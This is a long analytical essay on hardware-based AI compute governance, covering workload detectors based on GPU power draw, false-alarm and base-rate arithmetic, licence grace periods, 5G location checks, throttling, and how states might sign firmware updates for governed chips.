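In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a detector on a real chip, a single NVIDIA H200. The detector checks whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared, and it needs no examples of training workloads. The declared work was running a small language model, which included reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson recorded the current flowing into the chip during these activities and fitted a model of the normal pattern. The detector flags any current that differs enough from that pattern.

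On a separate test day, the detector flagged 0.6% of five-second windows while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle. It raised an alarm only when it flagged three of five consecutive windows, which happened once in 8.8 hours of declared work.

But the chip was idle for almost all of those hours. It generated text for only 28 minutes, with no alarms. That is too short a time to rule out a high rate, and Kimpson calculates an upper bound of 6.3 alarms an hour, or about 150 a day from one chip. A conventional classifier, tested on the same 28 minutes, raised three alarms.

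Total false alarms also increase with the number of chips. If each of the hospital's 64 chips had one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the hospital would have about 174 a day. One observed alarm is very weak evidence for such a forecast, but the calculation shows that a rate that looks low for a single chip can be unworkable for a department.

### Errors fall on unfamiliar work

An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for particular owners. The detector flagged every window of prompt reading when Kimpson left that activity out of the recordings used to build it. When the recordings covered only text generation, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. A detector built from a few minutes of text generation on one day also flagged 29% of the same activity on other days.

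A hospital that installed new scanning software might set off constant alarms until inspectors recorded the new program. These alarms would all be false if the rule forbids only large training runs, but correct if the hospital had agreed to declare every program and hadn't declared this one.

The simulated power meter has a similar weakness. Kimpson and colleagues tested harmless loads with a regular cycle, including a repetitive non-AI computation, inference requests arriving in a steady rhythm, and the oscillation of a chip's own power controller. They set the false-positive rate at 1% for ordinary inference and tried three ways of classifying the power data. All three flagged each of these loads in at least 97% of cases.

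A hospital processing a backlog of scans in regular batches or a climate simulation might produce a similar rhythm, although the researchers tested neither. If legitimate and restricted work produced the same power readings, even a better classifier could not tell them apart. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless signals for each facility, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments. Compiling the list would require access to the facility.

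Rahman and Tajdari also found that the classifier was less accurate on unfamiliar jobs. They report no errors on ordinary jobs when its training data covered the same chip models. When they left one type of ordinary job out of the training data at a time, average accuracy on the missing type was 97.6%. A laboratory with unusual software would be closer to the second situation.

They also tested a much simpler rule, based on how much arithmetic a chip does for each piece of data it fetches from memory. Of 286 set-ups that involved no training, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Some were image-recognition models processing large batches, which is similar to the hospital's work. The researchers picked these set-ups because they were difficult, so the 35% is not a forecast for ordinary jobs. Still, a regulator who chose a simple rule because it was easy to build into a chip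 could stop a lot of allowed work.

Reported false-alarm rates can also look better than they are when researchers set a detector's threshold on the same data they use to test it. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by an H200. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then added a rule for recognising a brief dip in power that occurs during training, and set its threshold so that it flagged none of the allowed recordings. The rule therefore added no false alarms on those recordings, but it did add false alarms when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others.

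Their 25 non-AI workloads were mostly basic operations, such as sorting and matrix multiplication, not complete scientific programs. Trying to catch disguised training can also increase false positives. When Kimpson rebuilt this detector with examples of disguised training, the share of prompt-reading windows it wrongly flagged rose from 2.4% to 100%.

### Repeated checks add up

A system that checks every five minutes runs 288 checks a day. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is about 94% (1 − 0.99²⁸⁸). With a 3.06% error rate and a check every 30 seconds, an allowed job would have an even chance of being falsely flagged within about 11 minutes.

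Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the hospital's work resembles training at nine o'clock, it will probably still resemble training at five past nine, because the chips are running the same software. In the most extreme case, 1% of facilities would fail every check and the rest would pass them all. The chance of a false alarm during the day would then be 1%, not 94%.

Both cases produce the same average number of false flags, about 2.9 per facility per day. Nearly every owner gets a few when errors are independent, but persistent errors all fall on the same small group of owners day after day. A second check by the same detector does not help a facility in that group.

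Kimpson and colleagues reduced the daily false-alarm rate by combining evidence from many observations. Their method keeps a running total that starts at 1. Every five minutes, it compares the latest score with 5,000 simulated scores from facilities without a large training run, and multiplies the total according to where the score ranks. A score near the middle multiplies the total by about 0.7, and a score just inside the top 1% multiplies it by 5. An alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000.

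Five scores in a row at the edge of the top 1% would raise an alarm. One such score followed by five middling ones would leave the total slightly below where it started. For allowed work, the multiplier averages 1, so the chance of the total ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the observation lasts.

That is how the researchers get from a false alarm rate of 1% per observation to 0.1% per 24 hours of observing one facility. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, they had three false alarms, or 0.15%. The margin of error is about 0.05% to 0.44%, so the result is consistent with the 0.1% target. In the hardest case they simulated, the method still caught 87% of training runs within a day.

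The calculation assumes that errors on allowed work are independent between observations. Kimpson and colleagues warn that false alarms at a real facility could be linked, for example if a background load persists for weeks. They recommend setting the threshold with data from that facility. Otherwise, a harmless but regular load could push the total past 1,000 within half an hour.

### Most flags are wrong when violations are rare

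Suppose an authority monitors 10,000 jobs a day, of which 10 are forbidden. The table shows the results at Rahman and Tajdari's rates (3.06% false positives and 98.9% recall) and at the day-long rates from Kimpson and colleagues (0.1% and 87%). Neither pair of rates was measured per job, so the table is only an illustration.

| Forbidden jobs per 10,000 | False-positive rate | Recall | False flags | True flags | Precision |
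|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.06% | 98.9% | 306 | 10 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 87% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 87% | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |

With the telemetry rates, about 97 of every 100 flagged jobs would be innocent. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4% for the same classifier, which is also correct, because most of their runs were training. The two calculations use the same error rates but different mixes of jobs.

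A low false-positive rate helps much more than a high recall. The detector with the 0.1% false-positive rate misses about one more forbidden job a day than the other, but it wrongly flags almost 300 fewer allowed jobs. To reach 90% precision with the same 10 forbidden jobs, a detector with 98.9% recall would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 9,000 allowed jobs. None of the studies has tested enough allowed work to demonstrate a rate that low.

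Precision can also fall because the limits are working. If they deter most violators and only one job in 10,000 is forbidden, the 0.1% detector still produces 10 false flags a day, and its precision falls from 47% to 8%. An official who judged the system only by how often its flags were right might conclude that it had stopped working.

Axelsson (2000) described the same problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every break-in could wrongly flag no more than about one event in 100,000. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. About half of the 0.1% detector's alarms are already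 false when 10 jobs in 10,000 are forbidden.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected. They eventually traced the problem to the rarity of real attacks.

For an owner such as the hospital, the relevant number is the false-positive rate, which determines how often to expect a false flag. Precision is useful to an official deciding how far to trust a flag. If the hospital ran 33 jobs a day, a false-positive rate of 3.06% per job would mean about one false flag a day, and a rate of 0.1% would mean about one a month. That improvement would matter a great deal to the hospital, even though more than half of the flags across the whole system would still be wrong.

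### Allowed training also raises the alarm

The table assumes that every training run is forbidden, but most proposals would allow a lot of training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a rule against training runs that exceed an agreed amount of computing. Such a rule would allow the hospital's researchers to train a small cancer detector.

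Suppose 500 of the 9,990 allowed jobs are small training runs. A perfect training detector would flag all 500 along with the 10 forbidden ones, so only about 2% of its flags would point to a violation. Getting better at recognising training can't fix this, because the rule forbids only some training runs.

The authority would also need to know how large each run was. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method would detect permitted training too, and that estimating its size would require measuring total energy use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, concludes that energy use gives only a weak bound on the amount of computing if the operator is trying to deceive the inspector. The bound becomes much tighter if the inspector can rerun the declared jobs and compare the results.

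An easier answer for small owners may be to exempt them. Scher and Thiergart suggest first excluding facilities that are too small for a forbidden run. A US reporting rule, in force from October 2023 until January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If each of the hospital's 64 chips performed 10¹⁵ operations a second continuously, reaching that threshold would take about 50 years. An authority could exempt the hospital from training detection altogether and lose very little.

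The exemption couldn't extend too far, because developers can split one training run between several sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may therefore have to monitor even relatively small data centres. They give the example of a site with 5,000 chips, which could contribute to a larger run but is still nearly 80 times the size of the hospital's system.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold at which a job is flagged. A lower threshold catches more forbidden jobs but also flags more allowed ones. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a low threshold, and a cloud company to prefer a higher one that flags fewer of its customers by mistake.

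*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) measures the trade-off for a detector that looks for signs of altered firmware in a device's power use. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, the detector caught 93.2% of tampered devices. Allowing 5% false positives raised this to 97.1%.

If those rates applied to the 10,000 jobs above, the lower threshold would add about 400 false flags a day and catch one more forbidden job every two or three days. That is roughly 1,000 extra false flags for each extra forbidden job caught. The lower threshold would make sense only if missing one forbidden job did at least as much harm as 1,000 false flags.

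If *p* is the probability that a job is forbidden, stopping it reduces expected harm when *p* times the harm of a missed violation is greater than (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false stop. If the two harms are equal, the authority should stop a job only when *p* is above 50%. If a missed violation is 99 times as harmful as a false stop, the threshold falls to 1%. People who believe that one forbidden training run could cause a catastrophe will therefore accept many more false stops than people who doubt it.

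The detector's score has to be adjusted for how rare forbidden training is before it can be used as *p*. Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier with equal weight on training and other work, so a score of 90% means nine-to-one odds that a job is training when the two are equally common. If only one job in 1,000 is forbidden training and the rest involve no training at all, the same score means a probability of about 0.9% that the job is forbidden. Stopping the job would then be justified only if a missed violation were at least 111 times as harmful as a false stop.

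The harm from a false flag also depends on the response. A flag that leads to a phone call takes a few minutes of the hospital's time, while one that halts all 64 chips delays its patients' scans. An authority could set a low threshold for asking questions and a much higher one for stopping chips. Computer security teams face the same choice when real hackers are rare. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes policies based on waiting times. For AI chips, waiting for more evidence would filter out errors that come and go, but it would not help an owner whose normal work always looks like training.

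## How long should a chip keep working after a failed check?

A grace period is the time for which a chip keeps working normally after it fails a check or misses a renewal. Many false triggers come from faults that people can fix within hours or days, such as a broken internet cable, a server that needs restarting or an error in an official register. If the grace period lasts until the fault is fixed, a legitimate owner such as a hospital may not notice the problem. However, a smuggler can also use the grace period to keep computing.

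The lengths discussed below come from proposals and calculations, apart from one simulation of location checks.

### Three ways to build a grace period

The simplest way is to make each licence last longer than the interval between renewals. If the hospital's licences last seven days and its chips renew them daily, the chips can keep working for six to seven days after the network fails, depending on when they last renewed. In general, chips whose licences last *L* and are renewed every *R* can keep working for at least *L* − *R* after the network fails. In the example at the start, the hospital's weekly licences came up for renewal only a weekend before they expired, so a fault that lasted the weekend stopped every chip.

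The same licence also delays a deliberate stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists revoking offline licences as a possible penalty for breaking limits on computing. But a chip with no internet connection can't receive a cancellation, so the authority can only withhold the next licence. If it decides this just after a renewal, the chip can keep running for up to *L*.

A chip that renews its licence more often can keep working through a longer outage. With a seven-day licence, it can run through a three-day outage if it renews every four days, and a six-day outage if it renews daily. Either way, the authority may have to wait seven days for the chip to stop. Petrie and Aarne point out that very frequent renewals burden operators, although software could handle most of the work.

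In Petrie's 2025 design, a new licence adds to the chip's remaining allowance instead of replacing it. If the authority issued a seven-day licence every day, after a month a chip would have saved up about six months of computing. To keep the reserve at about seven days, the authority would have to issue seven days' worth once and then one day's worth each day.

Another way is to store spare licences on the chip, as Petrie's 2024 firmware design allows. A chip with two spare weekly licences can keep working for at least two weeks during an outage. It can also run for up to three weeks after the authority stops issuing licences.

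A designer could instead build a countdown that starts when a check fails. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that periodically send certificates of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives within an expected time. A countdown can be longer for some failures than for others, whereas a licence expires at the same time whatever has gone wrong. However, the countdown would have to resume after a restart, or the owner could restart the chip to get more time.

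The countdown should cover wrong answers as well as missing ones, since Microsoft's safeguard failed in 2007 because it covered only silent servers.

### How much computing a grace period allows

Petrie's sample licence of 10¹⁵ clock cycles lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days, on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Suppose the authority wants to stop a company with 10,000 chips that have all just started new licences. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is roughly 40% of an H100's peak, the company can still perform:

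10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 588,000 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company could therefore do about a quarter of that amount before its chips stopped. The Act places extra duties on developers above the threshold but doesn't forbid the training, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. The result depends heavily on the number of chips:

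| Chips | Operations during one 6.8-day licence | Share of 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.5 × 10²² | 0.15% | 12 years |
| 10,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 24% | 29 days |
| 42,500 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 100% | 6.8 days |
| 100,000 | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 235% | 2.9 days |

These figures count only the computing done after the authority's decision. A company that had already finished 80% of a training run could complete it with 10,000 chips and a single licence.

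Petrie leaves the number of licences per chip to the regulator, who would weigh the burden on owners against the ability to halt chips in an emergency. It seems sensible to base that number on fleet size. If the regulator could accept 10²⁴ further operations from any one owner, it could give the hospital's chips licences lasting about 15 months. The owner of 10,000 chips would get a little under three days, and the owner of 100,000 about seven hours.

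The risk is that somebody collects chips from many small owners. Assembling 10,000 chips would take 157 systems the size of the hospital's. Petrie's 2025 design offers some protection, because a thief has to unplug the chips to move them, and that erases their allowance. But in the firmware design, spare licences would travel with the chip.

### Getting a licence to a chip that is offline

The days-long licences in Petrie's 2025 paper are meant to leave time for delivery by satellite or courier when the network fails. The grace period must also cover the time it takes to notice the fault. If the hospital's network fails at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until eight on Monday morning, 62 hours have passed. If a courier needs another day, the chips must keep working for 86 hours, or about three and a half days. A seven-day licence renewed daily would be enough, but one renewed every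 four days might not be, because it could have only three days left when the network fails.

Delivery is simpler with the firmware design because each licence needs only the chip's device ID. The owner can email the ID, so the courier makes only one trip. Scher and Thiergart note that an authority could deliver licences on a physical drive even to chips that never connect to the internet.

With the 2025 design, the hospital must send out the random numbers from its chips and wait for the signed replies. A satellite link could easily carry the data, which is about 640 kilobytes for 64 chips. A courier would have to travel both ways, and the chips would presumably have to stay on in the meantime, because a restart would produce new random numbers.

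Sending data out is also a problem for owners who keep their chips offline for security. Petrie acknowledges that these owners may worry about secrets leaking out with the random numbers. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. That would work with the firmware design, but the 2025 design needs traffic in both directions.

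One of Petrie's alternative security blocks needs longer licences for a different reason. Instead of cryptography, it uses a 10,000-bit secret shared with the authority, and each licence reveals 50 bits. Monthly licences, with some allowance for restarts, would total about 100 over five years and reveal at most half the secret, while daily licences would reveal all of it within a year. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block in one chip, which would then stop as soon as any block's licence ran out.

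### Very short licences for location checks

A location check that runs often may need a grace period of only minutes. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package to answer timed challenges through a nearby cell. Each valid answer that arrives in time gives the chip a lease, a short licence to keep computing. If an answer is late, the chip stops when its lease ends and starts again after the next successful check. An earlier design by other researchers erased a key after one failure, so the chip could never start up again.

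Rajaraman and colleagues set the time limit so that about one honest reply in 1,000 would miss it. They simulated 20 honest chips, each answering 1,000 challenges. Applied to the recorded times, a permanent lock would have disabled 11 of the chips, while leases would have stopped none of them for more than one round. Failures could be more common in a busy data centre, because the simulation had only one chip per cell and no other traffic, and the researchers tested the limit on the same replies they used to set it.

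The researchers leave the length of a lease to policymakers. In their test, a lease covered one round, so every late reply stopped the chip. If the check ran once a minute, each chip would stop about 1.4 times a day, and the hospital would have around 92 stops a day across its 64 chips. With a lease covering two rounds, a chip would stop only after two late replies in a row. If late replies were independent, the hospital would then have one stop every 11 days. That is a large benefit for allowing one extra minute of computing. If congestion delayed many replies in a row, the lease would need to be longer.

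Leases alone don't catch an attacker who passes most checks. The attacker could move a chip to a forbidden place and relay its replies through optical fibre to an approved cell. Over 50 kilometres of fibre, the extra delay made fewer than 1% of replies late. The authority would also count late replies and flag any chip with nine or more in its last 1,000. A chip without a relay averages one late reply per 1,000, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching nine if its late replies are independent. In simulation, the count flagged all 20 chips with a 100-kilometre relay, but only 14 of 20 with a 50-kilometre relay.

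### Stockpiling licences

An owner who expects trouble with the authority could save up licences. Suppose the hospital receives one licence per chip each week but needs only one every two weeks because its chips are often idle. After a year, it would have about 26 spares per chip, enough for another year at the same pace. Petrie's sample licence has no expiry date, so the spares would still work.

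Petrie proposes requiring attested proof that a chip has used its old licences. Petrie doesn't explain how the check would work, but it would be fairly simple because a chip must use its licences in numerical order. If the authority has issued licences up to number 43 and the chip attests that it last used number 41, the chip has at most two spares. The authority could keep to that limit by issuing number 44 only after the chip starts number 42.

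This lets the authority choose how much outage to tolerate, though the trade-off remains. Two spares might be reasonable for the hospital but far too many for a company with 100,000 chips. Renewal would also be more work for owners of offline chips, who would have to send out the attestations.

An expiry date would limit stockpiling without requiring proof of use. Scher and Thiergart note that a licence could run on clock time and include an expiry date. The chip would then need a clock that its owner can't alter. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the chip counts cycles instead, an operator could secretly leave it unused to save its allowance. They suggest usage reports as a possible remedy.

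### When states can't agree on the next update

The longest periods in these proposals apply to the rules themselves. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to their technical report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) imagine a group of major states or blocs whose keys are built into every flexHEG. All of them must sign each firmware update, and each update expires after a limited time. The first versions might last one month so that developers could fix bugs quickly. Later versions could last longer, perhaps three months, unless AI changed so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

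A three-month lifetime also lets an owner ignore new rules for up to three months. In 90 days, the fleet of 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The old rules would still apply, so the delay matters only for work that the old rules allow and the new ones forbid.

If the states can't agree on the next update before the current one expires, every flexHEG locks down, including the hospital's. A state could therefore threaten not to sign in order to win concessions. This would be especially dangerous if the state had secretly found a way around the limit on its own chips, because refusing to sign would then disable only everyone else's.

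Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the states extend the current version without changing its rules. The system might accept a single state's signature or require a majority. But if one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

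Requiring more signatures makes a secret extension harder but an honest one easier to block. If *n* states hold keys and an extension needs *e* signatures, then *e* states can collude to extend the old rules, and *n* − *e* + 1 can cause a lockdown by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other. With three blocs and a majority rule, any two could secretly extend the rules or threaten the third with a lockdown.

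Aarne and Petrie suggest two further safeguards. Chips could attest to the version they are running and block any return to an older one, although a state could hide some chips in a secret data centre and claim they were lost in transit. Each state's signing key could also be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and blocks approval of two conflicting versions. They leave the details of that system to further research.

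They also consider accepting the veto. Some people may want AI development to stop unless every major power agrees to it, given the possible dangers. The veto would be easier to accept if a deadlock stopped only the chips used for AI research and not those running finished models in hospitals. If the rules can't separate the two uses, a majority extension combined with attestation looks like the better compromise, though extending an old version leaves its security flaws unrepaired.

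### Which failures deserve a grace period?

A long grace period makes the most sense when the failure is probably innocent and the owner needs time to fix it. A missed renewal usually fits this description, at least for a small owner. The outages described earlier, at Microsoft in 2007 and O2 in 2018, each lasted less than 24 hours, so a one-day grace period would cover a licence server failure of similar length. A missed firmware update could reasonably get several weeks, because a hospital has to test the new version with its scanning software. The period should be shorter if the update fixes a flaw that people are already using to escape the limit.

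How long a chip should keep working after a failed location check depends on what the check found. A late reply can't show that the chip has moved, so letting it run for a few more rounds of checks, or a few days if a cable has broken, would do little harm. A very fast reply to a server in a forbidden country is much stronger evidence of a move. Most innocent explanations would then be faults in the server's clock or records, and a day might be enough for the owner to produce shipping papers.

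When a detector flags a job, a grace period is useful only if somebody investigates before it ends. Most flags could be false when forbidden jobs are rare, so stopping every flagged job immediately would be hard to justify. But if a climate simulation always looks like training to the detector and nobody examines it, the chip will still wrongly stop the job when the grace period ends.

A cap on total operations shouldn't have a grace period. Letting a chip do 10% more work after it reaches the cap is the same as setting the cap 10% higher. The owner can see the limit coming, so a warning at, say, 80% of the cap would be more useful.

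Tamper alarms are the hardest case because a grace period would defeat their purpose. Petrie and Aarne want the response to disable the chip before an attacker can extract its keys or get around the limit, and even a short delay might give the attacker enough time. But this means the chip would also be disabled immediately if the owner's cooling system set off the alarm by mistake. Better sensors could reduce these errors.

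### A chip that has lost its allowance

None of this helps a chip that has no allowance left. Suppose the hospital has seven-day licences and renews them daily, so its chips should keep working through a six-day network outage. If a storm also cuts the power for an hour, chips with Petrie's 2025 design restart with no allowance and can't work until new licences arrive by network or courier. A faulty meter that discards the rest of a licence has the same effect.

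Designers could let a chip run without a licence for a short time after each start, perhaps an hour, but its owner could then restart it every hour and never need a licence. To prevent this, the chip would have to count its restarts in protected permanent memory, which not every chip has.

Spare licences solve this problem in the firmware design. The other option is to keep the power on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers the same choice for chips that must keep certificates of their past work, either in secure storage or in ordinary memory with continuous power. For a hospital whose chips use the 2025 design, backup power could therefore matter more than a longer licence. A battery that kept the 64 chips powered through a one-hour outage would preserve up to seven days of allowance.

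## Can a chip slow down or keep some work running instead of stopping?

A grace period only delays a stop. When the time runs out, or a power cut erases the allowance, the hospital's chips still go from full speed to a complete stop. Designers could make the stop less abrupt in two ways. Graduated throttling would restrict a chip in steps, such as by limiting it to smaller clusters or lower speeds, before stopping it. A baseline ruleset would let a chip always run a minimum set of computations, even without a valid licence.

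Slowing an AI chip down and keeping some of its work running are both still proposals. The figures below are mostly calculations from simple assumptions. The closest precedent in a real product is a limit on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced with a graphics card in 2021.

### From a warning to a stop

Published designs mostly describe single restrictions, but an authority could arrange them in a sequence. If the hospital missed a renewal and didn't fix the problem in time, its chips would go through four steps:

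| Step | Forbidden work it hinders | Allowed work it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None directly | None |
| Limit on cluster size or bandwidth | Training runs spread over many groups of chips | Weather and climate models spread over many groups of chips |
| Lower speed | All of it, in proportion to the slowdown | Live services first, then long simulations |
| Stop | All of it | All of it |

A notice gives the technician time to find the fault, and lets a long simulation save its state and resume later. It also lets somebody running a forbidden job save it, but training programs save their progress regularly anyway, so the authority loses little. Ansari reports a similar idea for cloud companies from the researchers Egan and Heim. A provider would count the chip-hours each customer uses and set warnings at certain fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data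 or code.

The bandwidth limit targets large training runs. The version that holds traffic outside an approved group of chips below one gigabyte per second comes from a request for public comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that regulators could get much the same effect without new chips, by requiring data centres to use slow cables or to keep groups of chips physically apart. But nobody can swap cables every time a licence lapses, so a limit used as a step in graduated throttling would have to be in the chip or the network equipment.

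Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, is trained under this limit. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of updates is 140 gigabytes. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after every step. If a step takes 10 seconds and the link carries one gigabyte per second, each exchange adds 140 seconds, and the run takes 15 times as long.

That would be a serious obstacle if developers had no other way to train, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Google DeepMind work in which training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models. With that saving, the exchange adds only 1.4 seconds to each step, and the run takes 14% longer. Ansari notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

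Weather models can't save bandwidth so easily. They divide the atmosphere into blocks, and the model needs up-to-date values from a block's neighbours before it can calculate that block's next time step. Suppose a forecast runs on several groups of chips, and each time step takes half a second of computing followed by an exchange of two gigabytes between groups. On a fast network of 100 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 0.02 seconds. Under the limit it takes two seconds, so a forecast that normally runs in two hours takes almost ten, which is too late for a weather service that starts a new forecast every six hours.

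The limit could therefore delay the forecast far more than it would delay the training run it was meant to prevent. The hospital wouldn't notice the limit if its 64 chips formed a single group.

### An unlicensed chip at 1% speed

The offline licensing scheme gives a figure of 1% for the third step, lower speed. The scheme comes from RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper on how chips could help enforce American export controls.

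At that speed, an image analysis that normally takes two seconds takes 200 seconds, and a simulation that normally takes a day takes 100 days. A technician at the hospital could still copy results off the chips and run tests to find the fault, and radiologists could send about 18 of the most urgent images an hour for analysis. The weather service's two-hour forecast would take more than eight days, so slowing its chips would be no better than stopping them.

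Even a fallback to 1% of normal speed would greatly delay the largest fleets rather than stop them. If each chip normally sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 throttled chips would together do the work of 1,000 normal ones and reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days. With 10,000 throttled chips, it would take about eight years.

Ansari notes that RAND likened the scheme to Intel On Demand. Intel used it to unlock accelerators, which are circuits that speed up particular tasks, in its Xeon server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative*. Customers could pay once or buy a licence based on use.

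The comparison supports the claim that a manufacturer can build a function into a processor and keep it locked until the customer has a licence. It is less useful for judging how owners would cope with a failure. Intel's customers paid for extras on top of a working processor, so a customer whose licence failed would presumably have lost only the extras, whereas a failure under RAND's scheme would take away 99% of the chip's main function.

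Intel On Demand also looks like a weaker commercial precedent than it did when RAND wrote about it. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025. Software support and documentation had also disappeared, and the outlet concluded that Intel had abandoned the programme.

### When a partial slowdown becomes a failure

The authority could slow the hospital's chips to 80% or 50% of full speed, instead of 1%, while it looks into the missed renewal. But a live service can fail well before its speed nears zero, because the images keep arriving.

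Suppose the hospital's software takes two seconds on average to analyse an image and handles one image at a time. It can process 30 images a minute, and an average of 18 arrive, so its load is 60%. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where arrivals and processing times vary at random, the mean response time (waiting plus processing) is:

mean response time = 1 / (capacity − arrival rate)

At full speed, the capacity is 0.5 images a second and the arrival rate is 0.3, so the mean response time is 1 / 0.2, or five seconds. Lower speeds reduce the capacity but not the number of images:

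| Chip speed | Images processed per minute | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 5 seconds |
| 80% | 24 | 10 seconds |
| 70% | 21 | 20 seconds |
| 65% | 19.5 | 40 seconds |
| 50% | 15 | No stable value; the backlog grows by 3 images a minute |
| 1% | 0.3 | No stable value; the backlog grows by almost 18 images a minute |

Cutting the speed by a fifth doubles the response time, and cutting it by half makes the backlog keep growing. After eight hours at half speed, 1,440 images are waiting, and a new one waits about an hour and a half to be processed.

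Few radiologists would mind waiting ten seconds instead of five. The more serious problem with the cut to 80% is that it uses up spare capacity. On a busy morning, 27 images might arrive each minute. At full speed, the software can keep up, with a mean response time of 20 seconds if the rush lasts. At 80%, the backlog grows by three images every minute until the rush ends. An official who checked only the daily average would see a load of 75% and might think there was no problem.

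The same percentage cut in speed also affects owners very differently. In this model, the response time doubles when the speed falls to halfway between the load and 100%. That takes a 40% cut for a hospital at 20% load, but only a 5% cut for one at 90% load. An authority that throttled everyone equally would therefore do the most damage to owners who had bought no more chips than they needed.

A moderate slowdown does much less harm to training, because no patients are waiting for an answer. A 90-day training run takes about 112 days at 80% speed and 180 days at half speed. The run still finishes, and the developer can make up some of the lost time by adding chips. At between about 50% and 60% speed, the hospital's service collapses, while the training run takes at most twice as long. If the aim is to hinder large training runs and spare hospitals, moderate throttling does the opposite.

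Which part of the chip slows down also matters. A designer might limit arithmetic but leave the memory at full speed. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes how this can fail to have the intended effect. The H20, an NVIDIA chip that was mostly exempt from US export controls at the time, is well suited to inference. Developers now rely on inference to build new models because it generates training data and is part of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts.

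A limit on arithmetic alone could leave much of that work unaffected but still slow the hospital. Image-recognition models that process large batches do a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data they fetch, as Rahman and Tajdari found when a simple rule mistook some of them for training. Generating text usually depends more on memory speed. These effects are inferred from how the workloads behave, and no one has tested such a limit on them.

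### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA's mining limit avoided this problem by slowing only one kind of work. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced the limit a week before the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale. People were buying graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, and NVIDIA wanted more of the cards to reach gamers. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to control it, looked for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining rate by about 50% when it found them.

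NVIDIA also introduced a separate line of processors without display outputs for professional miners. This gave the miners it was slowing down an alternative, much as an authority could offer a licence for large training runs.

Wuebbling mentions weather simulation, gene sequencing, deep learning and robotics as other uses of NVIDIA's graphics chips. The announcement describes no slowdown for any of them, but it contains no test results, so it is evidence of what NVIDIA intended and can't be used to estimate a false-positive rate.

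A chip that slows only Ethereum mining should make few errors. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* described Ethereum mining as easy enough to detect. Every miner has to compute the same function, or the network will reject the result. AI training has no such required computation, and its power use and memory traffic can resemble those of a scientific simulation.

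Mining is also unusually easy to discourage. A card that runs at half speed earns a miner about half as much, so the miner may decide not to buy it, but a company or government that badly wants a powerful model might accept a training run that takes twice as long. Mistakes would also matter more. A driver that wrongly slowed a video game would annoy the player, while the same error in the hospital's software would leave the hospital with a growing backlog.

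### Work that a chip always allows

A baseline ruleset restricts what a chip can do based on the work it is running and the size of the cluster. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a flexHEG could revert to such a ruleset, instead of locking down, if its operating licence or current rules expired. They compare the baseline to a bill of rights because some forms of computing would remain allowed whatever the authority decided.

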